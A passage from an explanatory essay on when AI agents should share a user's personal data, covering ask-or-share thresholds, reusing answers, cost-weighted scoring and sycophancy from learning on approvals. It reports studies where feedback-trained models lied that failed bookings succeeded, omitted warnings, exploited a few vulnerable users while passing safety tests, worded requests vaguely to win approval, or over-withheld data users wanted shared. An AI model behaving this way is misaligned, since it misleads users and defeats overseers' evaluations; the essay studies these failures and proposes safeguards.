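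0.25 + 0.20 · 5(1 − p) + 0.02p

and it is the best choice only when p is between about 63% and 93%. Most of the change is at the lower end. When the agent thinks that Robb would probably refuse, asking gives him a chance to approve the message by accident, so it is safer to withhold it.

In Anthropic's test, people let through 86.4% of dangerous commands. If Robb approved messages he didn't want sent at that rate, and rejected 3% of the ones he did want, asking would never be the best choice, whatever the value of p. The agent would do better to go back to the 5/6 threshold for when it can't ask.

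Because of approval fatigue, the cost of a question also rises with the number of questions, rather than being a constant 0.25. Wijesekera and colleagues calculate that an earlier design for phones, which left only 10% of decisions to the user, would have interrupted people every three minutes. They warn that prompts about low-risk matters add to the problem, so an agent that asks about a hobby in the morning may get a less careful answer about an address in the evening.

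### Why evidence has to carry over

The agent in the earlier example, with ten types of data, ten recipients and ten purposes, could face 1,000 different requests. If it learned about each one separately, it could need 37,000 approvals before it stopped asking. An agent with a few corrections therefore has to use evidence from other contexts or other people.

Suppose Robb gives his phone number to restaurants, hairdressers, mechanics and dentists. If the agent counts each approval in one of these contexts as half an approval in each of the other three, it needs only 15 approvals per context to pass 95% in all four, or 60 in total instead of 148. But the weight of one half is a guess. If it is too high, the agent will over-share in a context where Robb's preferences differ, as ARIEL did when its model put unlike things on the same level.

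Other people's decisions can help the agent from the first day. Suppose 97% of people would give a restaurant their phone number, and the agent gives this norm as much weight as 20 of Robb's own decisions. The agent's estimate that Robb would approve starts at 97%, so it shares the number without asking. If Robb then rejects one such message, the estimate falls to 92% and the agent starts asking. It stops asking only after 12 approvals in a row. But a norm that only 90% of people follow can never by itself lift the estimate above the 95% needed to share without asking, however much weight the agent gives it.

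More evidence doesn't help if the context is too broad. If Robb approves 80% of messages that give buyers his address, the estimate will settle near 80% and the agent will keep asking indefinitely. The agent needs to find out what distinguishes the other 20%. If he rejects exactly the messages sent before a deal, the agent should split the context in two. It can then be nearly certain in each.

### Questions that pay off later

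The rule from Dong and colleagues compares the penalty for asking a question with the benefit to the current task. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, point out that an agent can reuse an answer. In their example, asking carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each task that uses it by 0.05. An agent that considers one task at a time never asks, because it would lose 0.10. But if four tasks use the answer, it adds 0.20, for a net gain of 0.05.

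They call the problem Active Preference Acquisition, or APA, and define the value of asking about a missing preference m, when T tasks are expected in all and t have already arrived, as

PPV(m) = E[ ΔU(t+1; m) + … + ΔU(T; m) ] − C(m)

ΔU(k; m) is how much knowing m would improve task k, and E means the expected value over the tasks that may come. C(m) is the cost of asking, which covers both the user's effort and the privacy risk of the answer. The agent estimates this value as follows:

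1. A language model picks up to ten unknown preferences from a fixed list, such as the user's preferred airplane seat.
2. It estimates how often each kind of task will come up.
3. A program solves three sample tasks of each kind with and without the preference, and measures the difference.
4. The agent multiplies the gains by the expected number of tasks and subtracts the costs. It asks the questions with the best return, up to a budget for each interaction.

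Wang and colleagues tested APA with Qwen3-8B on 180 invented users, each with 27 attributes and a series of bookings, purchases and meetings. Over 20 tasks, 576 missing preferences were worth learning and not too burdensome to ask about. Of these, 198 were worth learning only because the agent could reuse them in later tasks. APA learned 159 of the 198 (80.3%), while an agent that considered only the current task learned 10 (5.1%).

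The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that knew all the answers and future tasks, and chose its questions to get the best overall result, learned only 89 of the 198. APA therefore asked about many preferences when it wasn't worth asking. Its overall benefit was small. Over ten tasks, it scored 6.755 after deductions for asking questions, compared with 6.664 for the agent that considered only the current task, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Over 20 tasks, the 120 users who had at least one such preference scored about 2% higher with APA, which was significant. Asking about everything scored 4.918 over ten tasks, much worse than the 6.289 for asking nothing.

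The all-knowing program also never asked about any of the 198 before the first task that used it. An agent can therefore wait until a task raises the question, as long as it counts later uses when deciding whether to ask. Waiting also suits disclosure, because Robb can answer a question about his address more easily when there is an actual buyer.

Reusing an answer can also change the decision in the disclosure example. Suppose the agent is 96% sure that Robb wants a restaurant to have his phone number. Sharing without asking has an expected cost of 0.20, less than the 0.25 for a question. But if he will make ten such bookings and one answer would settle them all, sharing without asking has an expected total cost of 2, compared with 0.25 for the question, so the agent should ask. The example with 37 approvals assumed instead that each answer was about one message and was only weak evidence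 about the next. A question about a rule, such as "Can I give restaurants your number whenever I book?", comes closer to settling all the bookings at once.

Wang and colleagues didn't test disclosure preferences. Their agent learned facts that helped it choose a flight or a restaurant, but it never had to decide whom to tell. Their simulated users also answered every permitted question correctly and refused all questions about highly sensitive matters, so the study provides little evidence about the cases where over-sharing is most harmful.

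Answering a question also discloses information, so Wang and colleagues include a privacy risk in the cost. If an agent asks whether it may tell an employer about a pregnancy, the answer may reveal the pregnancy to the company that runs the agent. The agent can reduce this risk by asking only about information it already has and needs for the current errand.

### How people weigh the two mistakes

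The five-to-one ratio was invented, and direct measurements of the real ratio are scarce. The closest evidence comes from location sharing. In *Reflection or Action?* (2014), Patil, Schlegel and colleagues had 35 people name 16 relatives, friends, colleagues and acquaintances, and write rules for when each group could see their location. For the next 15 days, an app simulated about five requests a day from people on the list. It asked 16 of the participants whether to share their location. For the other 19, it applied their rules, then told them the result and asked whether they agreed. The table shows the percentage of all requests that the rules got wrong.

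| | Rules under-shared | Rules over-shared |
|---|---|---|
| Participants whom the app asked first | 33% | 10% |
| Participants whom the app told afterwards | 32% | 51% |

In the first group, the rules withheld too much about three times as often as they shared too much. Patil and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. Participants may have written cautious rules because they feared over-sharing more. The app also withheld their location unless a rule allowed sharing, so anyone who wrote only a few rules would have under-shared without meaning to. Some of the missed disclosures would have been useful, as when a participant's parents were on their way to drop something off.

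The second group's results suggest that people mind a disclosure more when they had no say in it. One participant knew that the requests were simulated but "still felt like my privacy was invaded". If this is common, asking reduces the harm of a wrong disclosure as well as the chance of one. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because this group disagreed with 83% of the decisions based on their own rules. The opposite decisions would have been right about five times out of six. Patil and colleagues are unsure why people disagreed so often.

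The study's payments also give a rough idea of what a question costs. Participants earned 15 cents for each questionnaire and another 50 cents for answering all of a day's questionnaires, so someone who answered all five in a day earned 25 cents each. The questionnaires took longer than tapping "approve", but even at that rate, one participant admitted to not always answering truthfully because of the tedium and interruptions. If a question costs 25 cents, a lost sale in the example above costs $1 and an unwanted disclosure costs $5. Many people would want far more than $5 to give a stranger their home address. At $100, the agent would have to be 99.75% sure before sharing without asking, which would take 797 approvals in a row. Counting approvals is impractical for information like that, so the agent needs either a clear rule or an answer each time.

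An agent could try to measure the ratio directly, for instance by asking Robb whether he would rather lose three sales or have one stranger get his address before a deal. If he would rather lose the sales, over-sharing is more than three times as bad for him as under-sharing. People may find such questions hard, but even a rough answer would be better than assuming the two mistakes are equally bad.

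### Scoring agents by cost

Accuracy gives over-shares and under-shares the same weight, since it counts every wrong decision once. F1 for sharing does too, and it also ignores correct refusals. The error rates from Groschupp and colleagues show how much this equal weighting can matter. Both models in the next table had the participants' written statements. Costs are per 100 requests, with each under-share counted as 1. The F1 scores and the last two rows are calculated from the study's refusal rates.

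| | Accuracy | F1 for sharing | Cost if over-sharing costs 1 | Cost if over-sharing costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 63% | 30 | 71 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 70% | 58% | 30 | 56 |
| Share everything | 45% | 62% | 55 | 277 |
| Withhold everything | 55% | 0% | 45 | 45 |

An agent that shares everything has a higher F1 score than Mistral and almost as high a score as GPT-4o. If over-sharing is treated as five times as bad as under-sharing, that agent is by far the worst of the four, and the agent that withholds everything is the best. The models could still be useful, because their instructions didn't mention this weighting. A model that gave reliable probabilities could apply a stricter threshold for sharing and would probably do better than always sharing or always withholding.

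Since the true ratio is uncertain, researchers can report results for a range of ratios, which lets readers apply the one they think is right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) does this for pretrial court decisions, where a false positive means wrongly treating a defendant as a risk. It compares judges with an algorithm for ratios from 0.01 to 100 and finds that the judges are preferable if a false positive is at least about as bad as a false negative. Similarly, Mistral's decisions are preferable to GPT-4o's if an over-share is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an under-share.

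A score for agents must also charge for questions. If O, U and A are the fractions of all requests that the agent over-shares, under-shares and asks about, and c_ask is the cost of a question, the average cost per request is

c_over · O + c_under · U + c_ask · A

The combined system of Wu and colleagues is 85.1% accurate when it decides every request and 94.4% accurate when it decides only the quarter it is most confident about and asks about the rest. These accuracies aren't enough to choose between the two modes, because the choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an under-sharing mistake counts as 1 point and a question as 0.25. If over-sharing is equally bad, deciding everything is better, with a total of about 15 points per 100 requests compared with about 20 for asking about most of them. If over-sharing is five times as bad, asking about most requests is better,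 with a total between 20 and 26, depending on which errors remain, compared with about 34 for deciding everything.

To calculate such a score, a study has to report both kinds of error, the number of questions, and how often people would have shared. Ideally, it would also rate how harmful each kind of error would be for each request. Otherwise, an agent that reveals ten people's hobbies gets the same score as one that reveals ten people's home addresses.

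## Whether learning from approval makes the agent sycophantic

To calculate a cost score, someone has to judge which disclosures were mistakes, and the obvious person is the agent's user, Robb. But if the agent counts every disclosure he approved as correct, it can improve its score just by getting more approvals. It might ask for approval in vaguer terms, or leave out the detail that would have made him hesitate.

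### What sycophancy means for a person's own data

Sycophancy usually means that a model agrees with people when it shouldn't. This definition is harder to apply to disclosure preferences, because the agent is supposed to follow Robb's wishes about his own address. If he is happy for every buyer to have it, the agent isn't being sycophantic when it sends it to them.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for calling a response sycophantic: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion; the response shifts toward that cue; and the shift damages the response's "epistemic integrity", roughly its honesty and accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) similarly studies "inappropriate agreement" and doesn't count respect for a genuine preference as a failure.

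For disclosure, the cue might be a string of approvals or a sign that Robb is tired of being asked. The last condition needs adapting, since no fact settles whether he should share his address. It could reasonably require instead that he wouldn't have approved if he had understood the request and thought about it, or that the information wasn't his to give. This covers four failures.

The agent may take a few approvals to mean that the person is generally willing to share information. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test of how an agent's memory can mislead it, includes an example very close to Robb's. A user has often given their address to delivery services, and now a buyer on a marketplace app wants to know where to collect a laptop. The assistant says that sharing the address with the buyer should work just as smoothly. This can be an honest error of inference, but an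 agent that gains from approvals has less reason to correct it.

An agent that learns from approval may drop warnings that the person dislikes. Suppose Muse points out that a buyer's account is two days old, and Robb, who is eager to sell the keyboard, rejects the message in irritation. If Muse learns only from that rejection, it may leave out the next warning.

The agent may also give in to Robb about sharing other people's information. Robb rates the agent, but it can't learn from his approval what his friend wants.

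Finally, the agent may word its requests so that he approves them. It could ask "Send pickup details?" instead of "Give a stranger your home address before you've accepted an offer?" when both describe the same message.

### How approvals feed on themselves

The loop needs no intention to deceive:

1. The agent proposes a disclosure in words it has chosen.
2. The person approves or rejects it.
3. The agent treats approval as success, so it makes similar requests in similar words more often. This can happen because a company trains the model on approvals or because the agent looks up what worked before.
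4. The agent also stores the approval as evidence of what the person wants.
5. Once the record contains enough approvals, the agent stops asking and gets fewer chances to discover a mistake.

In an invented example, many buyers want Robb's address before a deal, and on reflection he would give it to 20% of them. If the agent asks plainly, he approves exactly those requests. If it asks vaguely, he also approves half of the others, so he approves 60% in total. The agent uses each wording half the time in the first round, and after that in proportion to the approvals each received in the previous round. The vague wording gets three times as many approvals per request, so the odds that the agent uses it triple each round.

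| Round | Requests worded vaguely | Requests Robb approves | Requests he would approve on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 56% | 20% |
| 4 | 96% | 59% | 20% |

Robb's preference never changes, but after four equal rounds 51% of his recorded answers are approvals. An agent that weighted both mistakes equally would now share his address without asking. One that weighted over-sharing five times as heavily would not, because it needs an approval rate of 83%. But suppose this second agent had also asked whether restaurants could have his phone number, four times as often as it asked about his address, and he had approved 97% of those requests. If it pooled the two kinds of request, his approval rate would be 88%, and it would start sharing his address without asking.

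The problem comes from using approval as a reward and as evidence at the same time. An agent that used it only as evidence would take into account how it had worded the request. Robb approves every vague request when he wants the disclosure and half of them when he doesn't, so an approval raises the probability that he wanted it only from 1 in 5 to 1 in 3, and the agent should keep asking. It would also have a reason to ask plainly, since it would learn more from his answer.

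A similar loop can arise without any reward. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users with attributes from US census records, each of whom had 80 conversations with a support agent. When the agent could consult its memory, 38% of its responses mentioned or assumed something about the user that came only from an earlier conversation. Users often confirmed these details or didn't correct them, and the agent's next summary recorded them again.

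To test whether the loop reinforced itself, Kaneko and colleagues removed the agent's mentions of some attributes for ten conversations. Users then revealed 37 new values per 1,000 attributes, compared with 58 where the mentions stayed in. The drop was 2.3 times what one would expect from each mention's effect on the user's next message alone, so earlier mentions were also making later ones more likely.

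This study measured what people tell their own agent, and most of the people were simulated, though a pilot with eight real participants had results in the same direction. It still shows that a record can fill up with things the agent introduced. If Muse proposes to "send the usual pickup address" and Robb doesn't object, Muse may later treat "usual" in its notes as his word.

### Training a model to win approval

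In the clearest demonstration of what approval can teach, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to omit the drawbacks.

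These are the failures of misleading framing and missing warnings, though on a different subject. Williams and colleagues also tested a therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. An agent could likewise ask most people plainly and make vague requests only to those who tend to approve them.

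But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, and they call the setting with harmful choices unrealistic. The model also changed because they retrained it. An agent that stores Robb's decisions without training on them doesn't face the same pressure, unless its maker trains the underlying model on ratings from many users.

Real ratings favor agreement less strongly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had compared language model responses. They scored how much each response agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation.

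| | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, but the exceptions matter for disclosure. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap between the first and last columns was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters are ordinary users choosing between answers on an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The feedback an agent gets is probably more like Chatbot Arena's, because the person giving it wants something done.

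Automated judges can also push a model toward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained it separately with one that rewarded their opposites. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases after the first kind of training and 36.9% after the second. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. Twenty random values had effects in both directions.

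### What a memory of the person does

Even without further training, a model can become more agreeable when its prompt contains information about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

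The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations in the prompt, or with a short memory profile made from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
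| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The prompt with the memory profile also told the model to personalize its answer, so that instruction may explain part of the increase. Some of the increase also has nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

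Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test of 14 models, using 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases where the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% where the user seemed open to it. If disclosure works the same way, agents may be least likely to warn users who make it clear that they don't want warnings.

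Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the cause. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. Later, a model had to answer a question on which that belief would mislead it. They measured how often it switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems that extract short notes from conversations. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

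| What the model had | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The full conversation did little harm, so the problem lay in how the systems processed it. Bensal and colleagues tested the content and its presentation separately and found that both contribute. With the same minimal prompt, the model gave the user's mistaken answer to 12.6% of moral questions when it had the conversation and 27.7% when it had notes extracted from it. Presenting the conversation as memories raised the rate from 12.6% to 21.4%.

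Summaries caused about half as much sycophancy as the notes, with no consistent trend as they got shorter, so shortening the conversation wasn't the main problem. The notes tended to keep the user's belief and leave out the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction.

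An agent that learns disclosure preferences could lose context in the same way. If Robb let one buyer have his address after a warning, because he had accepted the offer, the agent might shorten this to "Robb shares his address with buyers", which leaves out everything that limited his approval.

Memory can also make a model use personal details where they don't belong, such as a user's hobbies in an answer about web security. This fault is called *over-personalization*. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and sycophancy, using 1,700 questions based on the conversation histories of 20 people. Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because a model without memory has no stored personal details to misuse. The sycophancy results are more informative. On a scale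 where 100 means full resistance to users' factual mistakes, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it.

Hu and colleagues also had users refer to past events that weren't in the model's memory. Giving GPT-4o-mini a memory lowered its resistance to these claims from 68 to between 22 and 27. This is worrying for disclosure because a user may wrongly recall that a friend has agreed to something.

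The memory systems often retrieved notes that had nothing to do with the question, and the models' attention to the notes was more than twice their attention to the question, even after adjusting for length. An irrelevant personal detail that is an annoyance in a chat with the user may be over-sharing in a message to a stranger.

These four studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed in the tests with user profiles, so memory doesn't always make a model sycophantic. But newer models can still become more sycophantic in some designs. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with notes from Mem0.

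### The missing test, and the opposite error

All of this research measures opinions, facts or advice. No published study appears to test whether an agent that learns from one person's approvals ends up sharing more than that person would want on reflection.

The test by Xie and colleagues comes closest. Its seven domains include privacy, health and finance, and it also has tasks in which an agent uses email or chat. The researchers filled each agent's memory with both sound and misleading entries, then gave it three related problems in a row, adding its answer to memory after each one. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution.

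Across the nine models' published scores, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 76% in the first round to 80% in the third without this feedback, and from 75% to 88% with it. (The paper's text gives 71.6% for the first round with feedback, which doesn't match its table.) On the advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe responses fell from 67% to 55% without feedback but rose from 66% to 80% with it. Some agents in the email and chat tasks passed on phone numbers and salaries because such details were shared in their stored examples.

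This is good evidence that biased approval can push an agent toward unsafe behavior within a few rounds. It doesn't show how often real people give such feedback, and the main results combine all seven domains. The test also compares each response with a fixed safe answer, so an agent that correctly learned that its user doesn't mind sharing something could fail.

Predictions of real disclosure decisions often err towards caution, and most of the entirely wrong predictions that Guo and colleagues examined were too cautious. An increase in sharing may correct that caution, so it doesn't prove sycophancy. An agent that resisted every such increase would remain too cautious for people who are relaxed about their data.

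However, those models were only predicting answers and gained nothing from approval, so the results can't show what an agent would do if approval were its goal. Such an agent might even become too cautious, since people rarely complain about information it fails to share.

### Keeping the record separate from the reward

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the agent for approvals and use them only as evidence of what the person prefers. Flemings and colleagues already use past decisions this way in ARIEL. For this to work, the record of each approval should include the exact question, any warning, and whether the agent or the person raised the idea, so that the agent can give less weight to approvals it got by asking vaguely.

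The memory studies suggest that keeping more context helps. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, which initially led the model to the user's mistaken answer on 41.0% of moral questions. The rate fell to 26.5% with a warning that memories might contain misconceptions, to 20.3% with the assistant's side of the conversation included, and to 12.8% with summaries in place of the notes. The last two changes also slightly improved the model's recall of facts. But the method for including the assistant's side often recorded the assistant's objections as the user's views, and the summary method didn't include a way to reconcile old information with new.

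The agent can also avoid assuming things the person has not said. Kaneko and colleagues told an agent not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them. This reduced what its records revealed to about the level without memory, while keeping most of memory's benefit to its answers. For disclosure, the equivalent would be to ask "Which address, if any, should I send?" instead of proposing to send the usual one.

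Hu and colleagues tested five other fixes, which filter or condense memories before the model uses them. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods that reduced over-personalization most (by up to 20.0%) often made the model worse at using memories it needed (by up to 8.5%).

Separation inside one agent also doesn't help if its maker trains the next model on thumbs-up ratings. Williams and colleagues tried to limit the damage by adding safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but made the models look better on standard safety tests.

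### A floor that approval can't lower

A shared norm can set a limit that approvals alone don't change. For other people's information, the user can only tighten that limit. For Robb's own address, loosening it should take a clear decision from him, such as confirming a rule, and not just a run of quick approvals. Groschupp and colleagues give a reason for having some limit when they warn that strictly following users' preferences can lead to less safe outcomes, because users tend to grant too many permissions.

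Writing the norm into the prompt isn't enough. Xie and colleagues added safety instructions, which cut unsafe answers to the advice questions from 76.2% to 55.5% in the first round but barely helped in the email and chat tasks. By the third round, 69.6% of the answers were unsafe with biased feedback, compared with 54.5% without it. A separate program that checks the data type and recipient before the agent sends anything should be more resistant to biased feedback, because the agent's memory doesn't affect it.

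A check can still miss behavior it wasn't designed to catch. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but steered users away from booking instead, which the filter didn't flag as harmful. Similarly, a program that blocks an unapproved address may not stop a misleading request for approval, so the agent should use wording fixed in advance for high-risk requests.

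If the floor is set too high, the agent again withholds information the person is willing to share, as when GPT-5.4 overrode a participant's openness by citing a coach's duty of confidentiality. The agent can make these errors less common by asking whenever the person's record and the norm conflict, and refusing outright only when the information belongs to someone else.

### Going back to old approvals

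Standing permissions are common enough to need checking. In Wu and colleagues' study, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. One privacy risk Xie and colleagues list is an agent storing consent to one disclosure as permission for all later ones. An agent could prevent this by giving approvals an expiry date, or by checking them again when the recipient or purpose changes.

Bensal and colleagues' results are encouraging here, because a user's explicit change of mind had a much larger effect than the assistant's objections. If Robb says "I only meant after I've accepted an offer", a memory system will probably keep that. But the agent has to ask him in a way that makes him think. If it asks "Keep your current sharing settings?", he could easily approve as carelessly as before. A better question is "Last month you let three buyers have your address before a deal. Should I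 do that again?"

The agent could also look for suspect entries itself. Xie and colleagues gave models a tool for correcting misleading memories, along with web search for the advice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers to those questions fell from 67% to 19% in the first round. With biased feedback, it rose to 30% by the third, and most models became worse at spotting misleading entries over the rounds. The agent can check a medical claim on the web, but for disclosure it still has to ask Robb whether he meant what he approved.

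### Scoring against later reflection

To tell whether an agent has become sycophantic, researchers need a measure that the agent can't improve by changing how it asks. They could show people a random sample of their approved disclosures a week later and ask whether they would still want them. In the fourth round of the example, Robb approved 59% of requests but would have wanted only 20%. He would regret about two-thirds of what he had approved, even though his approval rate had risen every round.

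The sample should also include messages that the agent withheld, or it will reward excessive caution. Researchers should look at each person's results separately. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit 2% of users scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because they behaved well with everyone else.

Judgments made on reflection can also be unreliable. People may judge a disclosure by what happened afterwards, regretting a reasonable one after an unpleasant visitor turns up or approving of a reckless one because they were lucky. They can also be persuaded, as may have happened when Groschupp and colleagues showed participants the model's reasoning. The review should therefore show what the agent sent, to whom and for what purpose, but not the agent's argument for sending it.

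Most people will also review only a few messages. If Robb would regret one approved disclosure in ten, there is a 12% chance that a sample of 20 would include none of the regretted ones. A company could combine small samples from many users to compare two versions of an agent, but it should keep the results out of the agent's training. Otherwise the agent would be trained to win approval in the review too, and it might learn to write reassuring follow-up messages beforehand.
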